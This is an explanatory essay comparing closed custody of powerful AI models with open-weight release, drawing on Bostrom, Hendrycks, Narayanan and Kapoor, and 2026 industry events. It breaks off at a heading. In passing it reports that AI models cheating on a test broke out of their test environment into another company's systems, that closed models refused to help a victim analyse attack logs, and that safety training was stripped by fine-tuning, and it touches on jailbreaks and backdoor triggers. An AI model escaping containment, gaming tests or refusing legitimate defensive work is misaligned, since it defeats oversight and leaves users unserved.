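# Who should hold powerful AI models: fragile custodians against wide release

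## What it means to hold a powerful model

Having custody of an AI model means keeping it and deciding who may use it. An organisation that has trained a capable model can run it on its own servers and sell access, or publish it for anyone to download. Some people want the most capable models to stay with a few well-guarded organisations because they fear what strangers would do with them. Others are more afraid of those organisations, which can split, go bankrupt, lose their secrets or fall under government control. Comparing these dangers requires knowing what a model physically is and what someone who has it can do with it.

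### Weights

The custodian of an AI model keeps a very long list of numbers. Current AI models consist of layers of simple processing units, loosely patterned on neurons, and the numbers are the strengths of the connections between units, called weights or parameters. During training, a program runs enormous numbers of examples through the model and adjusts the weights a little whenever the model errs. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has about three trillion weights (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). At one byte each, they take up about three terabytes, which fits on a hard drive from an ordinary shop.

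Developing a powerful model costs far more than copying one. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The main stage of training alone occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Anyone who gets hold of the finished file skips all of this. They still need powerful hardware to run a model as large as Moonshot's, but they can rent it from a cloud company.

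People who hold a model's weights can also change the model. Fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on new examples, lets a hospital adapt a model to medical notes, but it also lets a criminal undo the training that made the model refuse criminal requests. For this reason, *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) calls the weights the most important component for governance. The paper also distinguishes "open-weight" from "open-source" models. A company that publishes weights usually withholds its training data and much of its code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model or check what went into it. These missing parts matter less for custody, since a person can run and alter the model without them.

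### Hosted access, staged access and open weights

Bengio and colleagues list seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models whose weights, data and code are all freely available. Most of the argument over custody is about these levels.

| Arrangement | Who can monitor use | Who can alter the model | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access: people use the model through servers that the holder controls | The holder | The holder, for all users at once; customers only as far as the holder allows | The holder, at any time |
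| Staged access: selected users get the model first, others later | The holder, with fewer and better-known users to watch | The holder, who can set different safeguards for different groups | The holder, for one group or for all, unless the last stage is publication |
| Open weights: anyone can download the model | Nobody, beyond each user's own machines | Anyone with a copy | Nobody |

Claude Fable 5, which the American company Anthropic launched in June 2026, shows how much control a host has over the use of its model. Anthropic used classifiers, separate AI systems that check for misuse. When a classifier flagged a request as related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model answered instead, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic also required users to accept 30-day storage of all traffic, so that its staff could spot attacks spread over many requests.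 A bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours found no "universal jailbreak", a trick that broadly defeats the safeguards, but Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief trial. When someone finds a way around a hosted model's safeguards, the host can fix the flaw for every user at once.

A company can hold a model's weights without holding the records of its use. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced a way to detect misuse while leaving the stored data in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls. In November, Bonifacic's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (2026) reported that business customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. Many of these customers reach the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft platforms. A closed model therefore involves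 several companies, though Anthropic sets the terms for all of them.

In staged access, the developer usually hosts the model and opens it to different groups at different times. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software. In June it released one underlying model as both Fable 5, which everyone could use with its safeguards on, and Mythos 5, which the defenders could use with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic has continued this practice. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for the less restricted version. Anthropic doesn't give the weights to anyone outside the company at any stage.

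The stages can also lead to publication. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted service in late October 2026, promised on its Kimi blog to publish the full weights by 4 November, and did. For about a week and a half, Moonshot could still monitor, patch or withdraw the model. It had to make any changes to the public version before releasing the weights, and *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) recounts that the company measured the model's ability to write working exploits, programs that use a software flaw to break into a system, and deliberately reduced it. It is uncertain how well such a reduction holds up against a determined user with a copy of the model. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful examples from the training data can prevent malicious fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may also weaken useful abilities. A developer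 who wants that protection has to decide on it very early.

A developer cannot recall a model after publishing it. Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub, where people share models and code, can delete a model, which deters casual users but does not remove the copies people have already downloaded. The developer can issue a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Licences also offer weak protection. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's models even though the licence terms forbade it. They also cite research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it for a harmless purpose, and standard tests often missed the damage.

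Hosted access also lets others copy some of a model's abilities. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and the student picks up part of the teacher's skill. Bengio and colleagues write that some researchers have obtained highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. The method needs an existing teacher, so it cannot advance the frontier by itself, but it can spread a closed model's abilities without the weights leaving the developer. Anthropic has reported large-scale attempts to distil its Claude models, and the Fable 5 classifiers are meant to detect distillation, among other things.

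### How custody fails

Custody can fail in three ways, and the harm falls on different people in each.

**Containment failure** happens when people the holder meant to exclude get a model's weights or get to use a restricted model. Suppose a water company has approved access to a model that is very good at finding software flaws. A gang buys an engineer's password and spends a weekend using the model to probe other water companies before the holder notices and cancels the account. If the gang had instead bought a copy of the weights from one of the holder's employees, the holder could not have cut off its access. Anthropic has seen its models misused through business customers' stolen credentials. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a model's weights, though they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand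 the best-resourced attackers.

**Abuse of control** happens when the holder, or someone who commands the holder, uses the model against others. For example, a chief executive facing a parliamentary inquiry might have two loyal engineers turn off the safeguards on the company's model and use it to search committee members' hacked emails for something embarrassing. The classifiers and logs that catch misuse by outside customers would do little to prevent this, because the people who run them work for the chief executive.

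**Loss of service** happens when legitimate users lose a model because its holder fails or receives an order to stop. For example, an ambulance service might use a hosted model to sort emergency calls. If the holder goes bankrupt and its cloud supplier cuts it off over unpaid bills, the dispatchers have to go back to paper with no warning and no recent practice. Solvent holders can also interrupt service. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 and later restored them. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) attributes the episode to a government directive.

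The examples of the gang and the ambulance service both involve the holder's power to cut off access. A holder can use that power against a hospital as well as a thief, and so can an outsider who takes control of the holder. Better monitoring has a similar drawback, since it shows whoever reads the records more of what honest customers are doing. Stricter custody can therefore make containment failure less likely while making the other failures worse.

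Publishing the weights takes the power away from everybody. An ambulance service with its own copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and machines to run it on, could keep using the model if Moonshot disappeared. But the service would still depend on somebody deciding to publish the next version, and a company that gives away one model while keeping a better one can abuse the better one just as before.

The drawback of publishing a model's weights is that containment failure becomes certain and permanent. A developer that publishes on purpose has not strictly "failed" to exclude anyone, but everyone whom a careful custodian would have kept out can now have the weights. If a researcher finds six months later that the model gives real help with a biological weapon, the developer cannot recall it.

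The harm from wide access to a model depends on what the model can do. Criminals could all have a model that drafts passable business letters and do little damage with it. Bengio and colleagues describe the usual measure, "marginal risk", which is how much a release raises the risk to society above what existing models and other technologies already pose. Marginal risk is hard to estimate in practice, and it can mislead over a series of releases, because each one may add an acceptable amount while the total becomes large.

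### Training, holding and using

Arguments about whether AI is "concentrated" often go wrong because people count different things. They may count the organisations able to train a model of a certain strength, the organisations that hold a particular model's weights, or the people who may use it. A forum essay, *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"*, similarly distinguishes between developing AI, providing it as a service and controlling what it does, and argues that each can vary independently of the others.

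Few organisations can afford to train frontier models, yet by February 2026 at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5.2 has far fewer permitted users. Kimi K3.1 Pro has one developer but an unknown number of holders, because it was published. Publication did not give those holders the money, chips and data to train a successor from scratch.

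A commenter on the essay objected that users' control is insecure if only a few people or companies develop the models or provide the services, because those few can cut everyone else off whenever they like. The author replied that Amazon could in principle seize the servers it rents out, but it depends on its customers for revenue and has contracts with them, so in practice the customers decide what the servers run. The author conceded that power might turn out to have been more concentrated than it looked, for instance if a government nationalised the companies.

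The commenter seems to have the stronger argument about custody. A model can have hundreds of millions of users and still have only one holder. Revenue and contracts explain why a healthy company doesn't ordinarily shut out its customers. They offer much less protection in the cases that a worried customer has in mind, such as insolvency, a government order, or a takeover by a faction that no longer cares about next quarter's revenue.

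### The question in December 2026

The strongest models on offer in December 2026 are closed. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts Claude Fable 5.2 in the lead. The companies also have stronger unreleased models. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI gave some idea of what these can do, reporting that researchers testing them at each company had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The best open-weight models are Chinese and a few months behind. Raschka estimates that Kimi K3.1 Pro trails by about three months, and the research group Epoch AI puts the average gap this year at four.

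With a lag that short, the choice between open and closed has to be judged for a particular ability at a particular time, not for "AI" as a whole. An ability that one company has in March may be free to download by the summer, and from then on guarding the original protects very little. The answer may also differ between abilities, since translating a contract and breaking into a power station carry very different risks even when the same weights can do both. The better arrangement is the one with the lower expected harm, which is the sum of the possible harms, each multiplied by its probability. That sum has to include both the holder's own failures and misuse by others, because leaving out the first would bias it towards custody and leaving out the second would bias it towards release.

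## The case for a few guarded holders

People who want a few organisations to hold the most capable models usually begin by arguing that, if a technology lets one person do enormous damage, how many people have it matters more than whether most of them are decent.

### A technology that anyone could misuse

The best-known form of this idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put one back. So far people have drawn white balls (beneficial technologies) and grey ones (mixed blessings). The hypothesis is that the urn also contains at least one black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

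Bostrom illustrates the danger of wide access by imagining that atomic bombs had been easy to make. A real bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. In his scenario, a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass would have been enough. Physicists could not have kept the secret for long, and no government could have confiscated all the world's glass. Bostrom thinks hundreds of people would each have destroyed a city, some for ideology or extortion and some just to see what would happen.

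The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing even the most hated crimes, no institution can reliably solve the most serious problems between states, and people have the usual wide range of motives. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

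A few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual" and finds it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide. Punishment would not deter them. Halving their number might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether devastating the world with a new weapon would take one willing user or thousands.

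The same reasoning applies to access, and it favours strict custody over mild restriction. Halving the number of people who can use a dangerous model would do little to reduce the risk, but cutting it from billions to 500 could do a great deal. If one person in a million belongs to the residual, a random group of 500 has about a 1-in-2,000 chance of including one. The real chance would be higher, since people who want to misuse a model will try harder than others to get into the group. Bostrom suggests a similar arrangement for biology, in which a few closely monitored companies would synthesise DNA as a service and nobody else could buy the machines. Hosted access to an AI model works in much the same way.

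Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that the hypothesis is false. The economist Robin Hanson replied in a blog post, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, warning against basing policy on unlikely extreme cases and saying he had yet to see a data series showing that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, germs or hacking. Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on such a trend, because one sudden invention would be enough. But anyone who applies the argument to AI still has to show that a particular model gives small groups this kind of power. Bostrom thinks a technology that let five semi-skilled people build one small nuclear bomb in a year might not qualify, but one that let them make a pathogen able to kill billions with the same effort would.

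### Why one optimist is enough

A dangerous model can also become public without anyone intending harm. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group in which every member wants what is best for everyone and any member can act alone. The most optimistic member then decides for all of them, and is likely to be too optimistic.

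Suppose that five companies have each trained a model with the same worrying ability. The true value of publishing such a model is −1, so the world would be better off if nobody did. No company knows this, so each estimates the value with its own random error, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and publishes if its estimate is positive. A company therefore publishes by mistake when its error is greater than 1, which has a probability of 16%. The probability that all five hold back is 0.84 to the fifth power, or about 0.42, so there is a 58% chance that at least one publishes.

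In general, with N actors and a true value V below zero, the probability of a mistaken release is 1 − F(−V)^N, where F(x) is the probability that an error is smaller than x. The formula gives these results:

| True value of release | 1 actor | 5 actors | 20 actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16% | 58% | 97% |
| −2 | 2% | 11% | 37% |
| −3 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 3% |

The left-hand column measures harm in units of an actor's typical error, so the curse is worst when the harm is small compared with the uncertainty. Five well-meaning companies would almost never publish an obviously catastrophic model, but they would often publish one whose danger was real and hard to judge. Developers do find the danger of a new model hard to judge.

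The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. Companies that rely on the same safety tests tend to make the same mistakes, and if their errors were identical, the five would behave like one actor and the risk would fall back to 16%. Commercial motives raise the risk, because a company that expects to gain customers or prestige from publishing has an incentive to believe that publishing is safe.

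Bostrom and colleagues propose to remove the bias with a "principle of conformity", under which each actor becomes less willing to act alone. The actors can pool their evidence, though sharing it may itself spread dangerous information. They can also discount their own optimism by asking what it would mean if everyone else had considered the same question and decided against acting. If the true value is drawn from a standard normal distribution, four actors do best by acting only on estimates above about 1. In the example, this threshold would cut the chance that one of four companies publishes from about 50% to 9%.

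Or the actors can defer to the group, whatever they privately think. If the five companies took a majority vote, at least three would have to make the same mistake, and the chance of publication would drop from 58% to about 3%. Scientists did something similar in 1974, when a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines for resuming the work.

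Deferring to national law doesn't always help, because each country decides separately and the most permissive one determines the outcome. An American rule against publication would not have bound Moonshot, a Chinese developer. Putting the decision to a vote among developers raises another problem, since two of three might favour a release that nearly everyone affected by it would oppose. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether those people should vote too.

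A lone actor can also wrongly block something good. If release is worth +1 and each of five companies has a veto, the same calculation gives a 58% chance that at least one company stops it. Bostrom and colleagues cite the vetoes of the United Nations Security Council as a case where this may happen. Requiring every developer to consent before anyone publishes would therefore replace a bias toward release with a bias against it. Supporters of restriction can answer that wrongly withholding a model is easier to correct, because a company can publish a withheld model later but cannot take back a published one.

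History doesn't clearly support conformity either. Bostrom and colleagues concede that many advances came from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved, and they discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most colleagues with access presumably would not have. A forum essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, uses this concession to argue against them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. The past record is also less reassuring if some possible technology could destroy civilisation, since one very bad release could outweigh a long run of good ones.

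### What supporters of restriction propose

The two arguments favour keeping some models from the public, but they don't establish which models or how to do it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives a fairly detailed answer, modelled on how states keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists. Its "nonproliferation" programme has defences at several points, on the assumption that each will sometimes fail.

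Controls would start with advanced AI chips. Sellers would need a licence naming the buyer, and inspectors would check that the chips stayed where the buyer said they were. A chip can also estimate its position from the time signals take to reach known landmarks, accurately enough to tell which country it is in, and could switch itself off if it was in the wrong one.

Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to secure model weights against well-funded terrorists and employees who might leak a model on principle, but they consider it implausible to keep out the most capable states. Trying would take years and drive away foreign researchers, on whom American companies depend. They think publishing the weights may be far worse than theft by a rival superpower, because a superpower is much less likely than a terrorist to make a biological weapon. They therefore propose an international ban on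 publishing the weights of any model that matches an expert virologist.

Hosts would filter requests to the strongest models and give fuller access to virologists who proved their identity. Governments would test the safeguards, and developers would be partly liable by default if someone used their model to cause great harm.

Hendrycks and colleagues favour spreading a technology widely when it helps defenders more than attackers. They would restrict capabilities in biology and in attacking critical infrastructure, which they think favour attackers. They want the restrictions to give governments time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment, and do not expect them to work forever.

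Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, holds a less restrictive position than people often describe. In July 2026 some American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Amodei responded in a statement on Anthropic's website that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

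Amodei instead supports three measures:

- The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should crack down on smuggling.
- It should act against industrial-scale distillation, which he says can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones.
- All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should go through mandatory safety testing before release, for cyber, biological and alignment risks.

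The first two measures mainly address his greatest fear, that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than the United States and use them for conquest or repression. He points out that open weights are irrelevant to this fear because such a government could train its most dangerous model in secret. Testing addresses his second fear, that people will misuse powerful models or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning they pursue aims their developers did not intend. He thinks open models may carry more of this risk, but that tests should settle the matter case by case. The testing would have to be global, and he believes China might agree to it because biological weapons threaten China too.

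Amodei does not say what should happen when a model fails mandatory testing. If the developer could not release it, the rule would be harder on open models in practice, even though it treats open and closed models alike, because only a company that hosts its model could count monitoring as a safeguard. For the most dangerous abilities, mandatory testing could work much like a ban on publishing the weights of models with virologist-level skills.

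### The holder's own motives

These proposals depend on the holder being trustworthy, and the arguments for them assume it. Bostrom's figure of one in a million is a guess at the share of people who would destroy civilisation. It gives some reason to believe that none of a company's ten directors would start a plague, but not that none would use a superior model to ruin a competitor or silence a critic, because greed and ambition are common. The unilateralist's curse doesn't address such misuse either, since it assumes that everyone acts for the common good.

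Bostrom warned that a world government could become a "single point of failure", because a harmful ideology or interest group that captured it might never allow an alternative. He also said that his paper left most of the arguments against stronger surveillance and global government for others to weigh, so he did not present it as an overall case for central control.

Hendrycks and colleagues reject the most extreme form of central control, a single American project to build superintelligence first and dominate everyone else, mainly because China would not wait to be dominated and might sabotage the project. Rivalry between states could restrain how each acts abroad, but it does little to protect a country's own citizens. The nonproliferation measures don't fill this gap, since they mostly target customers, thieves and smugglers.

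Restriction also requires trust in the government that enforces it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that governments would need more and more power as dangerous abilities became easier to obtain. A government might start by licensing releases and end up deciding what research anyone may publish. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of restriction to say in advance where they would stop. The proposed ban on virologist-level weights at least partly answers them, because it applies only to models with that one ability.

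Supporters can reply that trusting a bad holder is easier to reverse than releasing a dangerous model, because a court or legislature can remove the holder but nobody can recall a published model. This reply works as long as the court or legislature still has power over the holder. If a holder used its model to escape their control, the mistake could be as permanent as publication.

### Who gains from restriction

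Companies that sell access to closed models also profit when people cannot get similar models free. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, reports that Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it uses fear to obtain rules that only it could easily follow. Anthropic has a lot of money at stake, with revenue running at $65 billion a year by August 2026. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* put its valuation in May at $965 billion and reported that it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic was also the only leading AI company that refused to sign an open letter against restrictions on open-weight models. The Next Web reported that Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese open-model company 01.AI, found its missing signature more interesting than the signatures on the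 letter.

Amodei replied in August that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and favour smaller ones. According to Kahn, he said that many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or apply only to the most advanced models. He added that open weights only partly address concentrated economic power, because training and running the models still requires expensive computing.

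The accusation of self-interest is partly fair when applied to particular proposals. Action against distillation would protect Anthropic's product, and chip controls would hold back its Chinese competitors. But Amodei opposed a ban on Chinese open models, even though he observed that it would also have protected Anthropic's product. The arguments also have roots outside the industry. Bostrom and colleagues described the unilateralist's curse five years before Anthropic existed. Supporters of wide release have commercial interests too. Jensen Huang, who led the open letter, runs Nvidia, which sells the chips that people need to run downloaded models.

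A company's financial interest is a better reason to check its evidence than to dismiss its argument. But outsiders often can't check, because a company that says its unreleased model is too dangerous to publish usually controls both the test results and outsiders' access to the model.

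## The case for wide release

Supporters of open weights argue that a holder outsiders cannot check is itself a danger. 25 companies and organisations made this argument in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter dated 24 July 2026. They warned that attackers can break into closed models or misuse them, and that such models may "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". They also said that relying on a few closed models for the most advanced AI creates "a small number of single points of failure", meaning parts whose breakdown stops everything that depends on them.

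### Who signed the letter

The first signers of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, the French developer Mistral and Hugging Face. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were missing, and The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* (2026) pointed out that these three would gain most if Washington blocked Chinese open models. Google and OpenAI then signed over the weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). In *Open letters about AI development* (2026), Willison counted 235 signers on 2 August, and Microsoft's copy of the letter had more than 270 a day later.

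Most of the signers had something to gain. Forlini (2026) describes their interests in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*. Replit sells software built on other companies' models, and its president hoped that Chinese models would "apply some price pressure". OpenAI's interest is less obvious, since it mostly sells closed models. It had just had to work closely with the government before releasing a model of its own, and Forlini suggests that it may have feared officials would decide what any company could offer.

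The signers asked the government for more computing power for startups and researchers, investment in shared datasets and testing tools, and no "premature restrictions" on open models. They did not ask any company to publish its best model, so a company could sign the letter and still keep its strongest weights to itself. The single points of failure would then remain. The signers also conceded that developers cannot control weights once they are published and that modified versions are hard to trace.

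### A downloaded model keeps working

Nobody else can switch off a model that runs on its user's own machine. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Journal of Democracy, 2026), Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation, which trains activists to use AI, imagines a dissident planning a protest overnight. If she uses a hosted model, the company can read her questions, and her government can ask the company for them. She may not be able to use it at all, because hosted models generally require a credit card from a trusted bank. If she runs a model on her laptop, no company can see her plan or refuse to serve her.

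Hugging Face needed this kind of independence in July 2026, after OpenAI models that were trying to cheat on a test broke out of their testing environment and into its systems. Axios reported that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the logs of the attack, commercial closed models refused on security grounds, so the company used open models that it could run itself. The closed models refused because their safeguards could not distinguish a victim from an attacker, not because a holder had collapsed or received a government order.

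Many organisations could be in a similar position. Three providers handle about 88% of the requests that American companies' software sends to AI models, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026). Its author works for Reflection, one of the letter's first signers.

But few people own a machine that can run the best open models. At one byte per weight, a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory could hold about 1% of a model with three trillion weights. Storing each weight less precisely, in half a byte, would still leave a file of about 1.5 terabytes. Smaller models run on laptops and phones, though Gladstein admits that the phone-sized ones are too weak for the assistants activists need. A dissident who wants a strong model will probably have to rent a server from someone who can cut her off.

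Open weights still help her, because she can take the same model to another cloud company, which a customer of a closed model cannot do. How much they help depends on how many cloud companies she can choose from and whether one government can give orders to all of them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 count that found public cloud sites with AI chips in only 30 countries. China and the United States together had 49 of these sites, and the rest of the world had 52.

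A downloaded model also becomes outdated, because it has no information about events after its training and newer models overtake it. Its owner can add new facts by fine-tuning but cannot turn it into a next-generation model. The computer scientist Andy Konwinski, who co-founded two companies that signed the letter, puts the full cost of training a new frontier model in the billions of dollars. His essay, *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), otherwise defends open research.

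Users of open models depend on developers continuing to publish them, and developers change their minds. A 2024 Chatham House essay describes how Mistral started in 2023 as an open-source laboratory and decided within a year not to publish its latest model. Support for open models can also depend heavily on one person. Gladstein writes that when Jensen Huang resigned as head of Nvidia, people in the industry feared that the company's support for open weights would weaken, and they were relieved when he returned.

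A downloaded copy keeps working when the hosted service stops, but it gradually becomes outdated. It may be enough for an ambulance service while it arranges a replacement, but it is less useful to a security team facing attackers who have this year's model.

### Many people can look for mistakes

Konwinski's main argument is about safety. He writes that "safety is error correction" and that medicine, aviation and engineering improved because people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes. He argues that if AI could cause disasters on the scale its developers describe, more of the best researchers should be studying it. Instead, universities have almost no access to the most advanced systems, and a scientist who wants to work on one usually has to join a company.

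Researchers who study a hosted model mostly see its answers. The holder can change the model between experiments or close their accounts. Konwinski mentions a policy that let Anthropic silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training a competing model. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but an affected researcher might have published results about a deliberately weakened model. Researchers who have the weights can measure what happens inside the model, retrain it to see whether unwanted behaviour returns, and give another laboratory an identical copy to check their results.

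The letter's signers compare this with open-source software, in which strangers find and fix one another's errors. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because people write software in a language that other people can read. A reviewer can find the line that checks a password and see that it is wrong. Nobody wrote a model's weights, and no single number among three trillion makes the model recommend the wrong dose of a drug. Researchers can learn something from the model's internal activity, but much of their work is still trying inputs and watching the results. If a developer had trained a model to misbehave whenever a prompt contained a rare phrase, thousands of examiners might never type it.

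Developers could make models easier to examine by publishing the training data and code along with the weights, as the Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) argues. An examiner could then look for the training examples that caused a model's bad behavior. Most open-weight releases don't offer this advantage over closed models.

An open model is also harder to repair than an open-source browser, because its developer may have to retrain it rather than fix a faulty line of code. Forlini quotes Dario Amodei disputing the letter on this point. Amodei doubts that open weights "necessarily make it easier to develop safeguards" and thinks the opposite is at least as likely.

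Closed models share some of this weakness. Gomes describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to undo the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo with only ten examples, spending less than $0.20. Restricting open weights would not have prevented that attack, but OpenAI could respond by screening the training examples or ending the service, and a developer loses both options once it publishes the weights.

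The argument that outsiders should be able to examine models best supports giving outside researchers deep access to them. Publishing the weights provides that access, but a holder could also let selected researchers work on an unpublished model. A supporter of release could reply that the holder would then be choosing its own critics.

### Spreading power

An older argument for openness concerns political power more than safety. Elon Musk, a founder of OpenAI, said in 2015 that the best defence against the misuse of AI was to give it to as many people as possible, so that no small group would have a superpower that everyone else lacked. Nick Bostrom examined this idea in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), considering developers who promptly published all their code and scientific ideas. More groups could then build nearly the best AI, so any one of them would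 be less likely to pull far enough ahead to keep the benefits for itself.

In Bostrom's analysis, openness would leave influence over the future roughly following existing wealth and power. If everybody has the same methods, the remaining advantages are data and computing power, which richer organisations can buy and governments can partly control. Some people may prefer this distribution of influence to control by whichever laboratory happens to make a breakthrough, but it isn't the equality Musk described.

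Openness could even help a small, unknown group take control, if computing power were plentiful and only one idea were missing. Suppose that one team has 1,000 researchers and fifty other teams have 20 each. If they all share their ideas, and each researcher is equally likely to find the last one, the small teams together have a 50% chance of winning. If every team has to make all the discoveries alone, size matters more, so secrecy favours large organisations. For example, if a team's chance rose with the square of its size, the fifty small teams together would have only about a 2% chance.

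Most developers in 2026 have limited computing power, so Bostrom's first case fits the present better. Gomes cites a 2025 estimate that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's large AI clusters, and China about 15%. Publishing weights also equalises less than the openness Bostrom described, which included code and scientific ideas.

Suppose a government with 100,000 AI chips and an opposition party with ten both download the same model. The government can run 10,000 times as many copies to read messages, write propaganda or search for software flaws. It may also have a better model that nobody else has seen. The opposition still gains something, because the government is no longer the only one with such a tool, and the opposition doesn't need equal computing power to check a budget or protect its own messages. Gladstein reports that activists have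 used AI to build apps for the families of jailed dissidents and tools for communicating when the internet goes down. These benefits are real, but they don't show that open models could stop a government determined to use AI for repression.

Bostrom also thought that spreading the ability to build AI would make it harder for anyone to be careful. If the leading developer needed six more months to make its system controllable, it could delay without being overtaken only if its lead was longer than that. Openness shortens leads, which adds pressure to rush. It also adds competitors and, as with the unilateralist's curse, this makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

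### Defences that outlast restrictions

The remaining argument starts from the premise that dangerous abilities will spread and concerns how best to prepare. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue for resilience, the capacity of a system to deal with harm. Policies for resilience make targets harder to damage, on the assumption that some attackers will get dangerous abilities, whereas restriction is meant to keep those abilities from them. Controls on dangerous biological materials, for example, work whether a terrorist learned the method from a chatbot or a textbook.

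Narayanan and Kapoor expect restriction to weaken over time because many people already know how to build capable models and building them keeps getting cheaper. If the cost of training a given model halved every year, a model that cost $1 billion today would cost about $1 million in ten years. A government trying to stop such models from spreading would have to watch more and more organisations. People who had relied on the restriction might have neglected other defences, and one leak or cheaper training method would expose them all.

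Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that restriction would leave most software running on the same few models, so an attacker who found one flaw could exploit it everywhere. They compare this with the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. But publishing models doesn't guarantee variety. Bostrom pointed out that openness encourages developers to reuse the same designs, which may give their systems the same flaws. If thousands of companies built products on one free model, those products could all be vulnerable to the same attack, and the model's developer could not patch the companies' copies.

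Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, adds that users who lose access to a legal open model may turn to unauthorised copies or foreign services that nobody is monitoring. He cites a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom knew or suspected that employees were using AI tools their organisations had banned. He also mentions a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in about eight months. These examples show that people evade restrictions, but not how many people the restrictions stopped. A ban on publishing weights would also apply to a few developers, who are easier to supervise than millions of office workers.

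Much of the case for resilience is a case for spending on defence, which governments can do without publishing any models. A hospital can repair its software and a laboratory can screen its DNA orders while the most dangerous models stay closed. Even a few months of restriction would be valuable if people used the time to prepare. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access might help in the short run, and admit that American government efforts on resilience have been underwhelming. Publishing a dangerous model before the defences exist would leave people unprotected.

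The time needed to prepare varies with the threat. Amodei's reply to the July letter, as PPC Land describes it, gives the example of an engineered pandemic, which would take years to defend against even in the best case. Resilience is a better answer to threats where defenders can act about as fast as attackers.

Narayanan and Kapoor favour release as a way to promote competition and give defenders good tools. They distinguish it from measures such as early-warning systems and whistleblower protection, which would help whatever AI turns out to be. They acknowledge that open releases might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and they recommend proceeding cautiously and being ready to change course. A government could stop further releases, but it could not recall models already published.

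### How far the supporters would go

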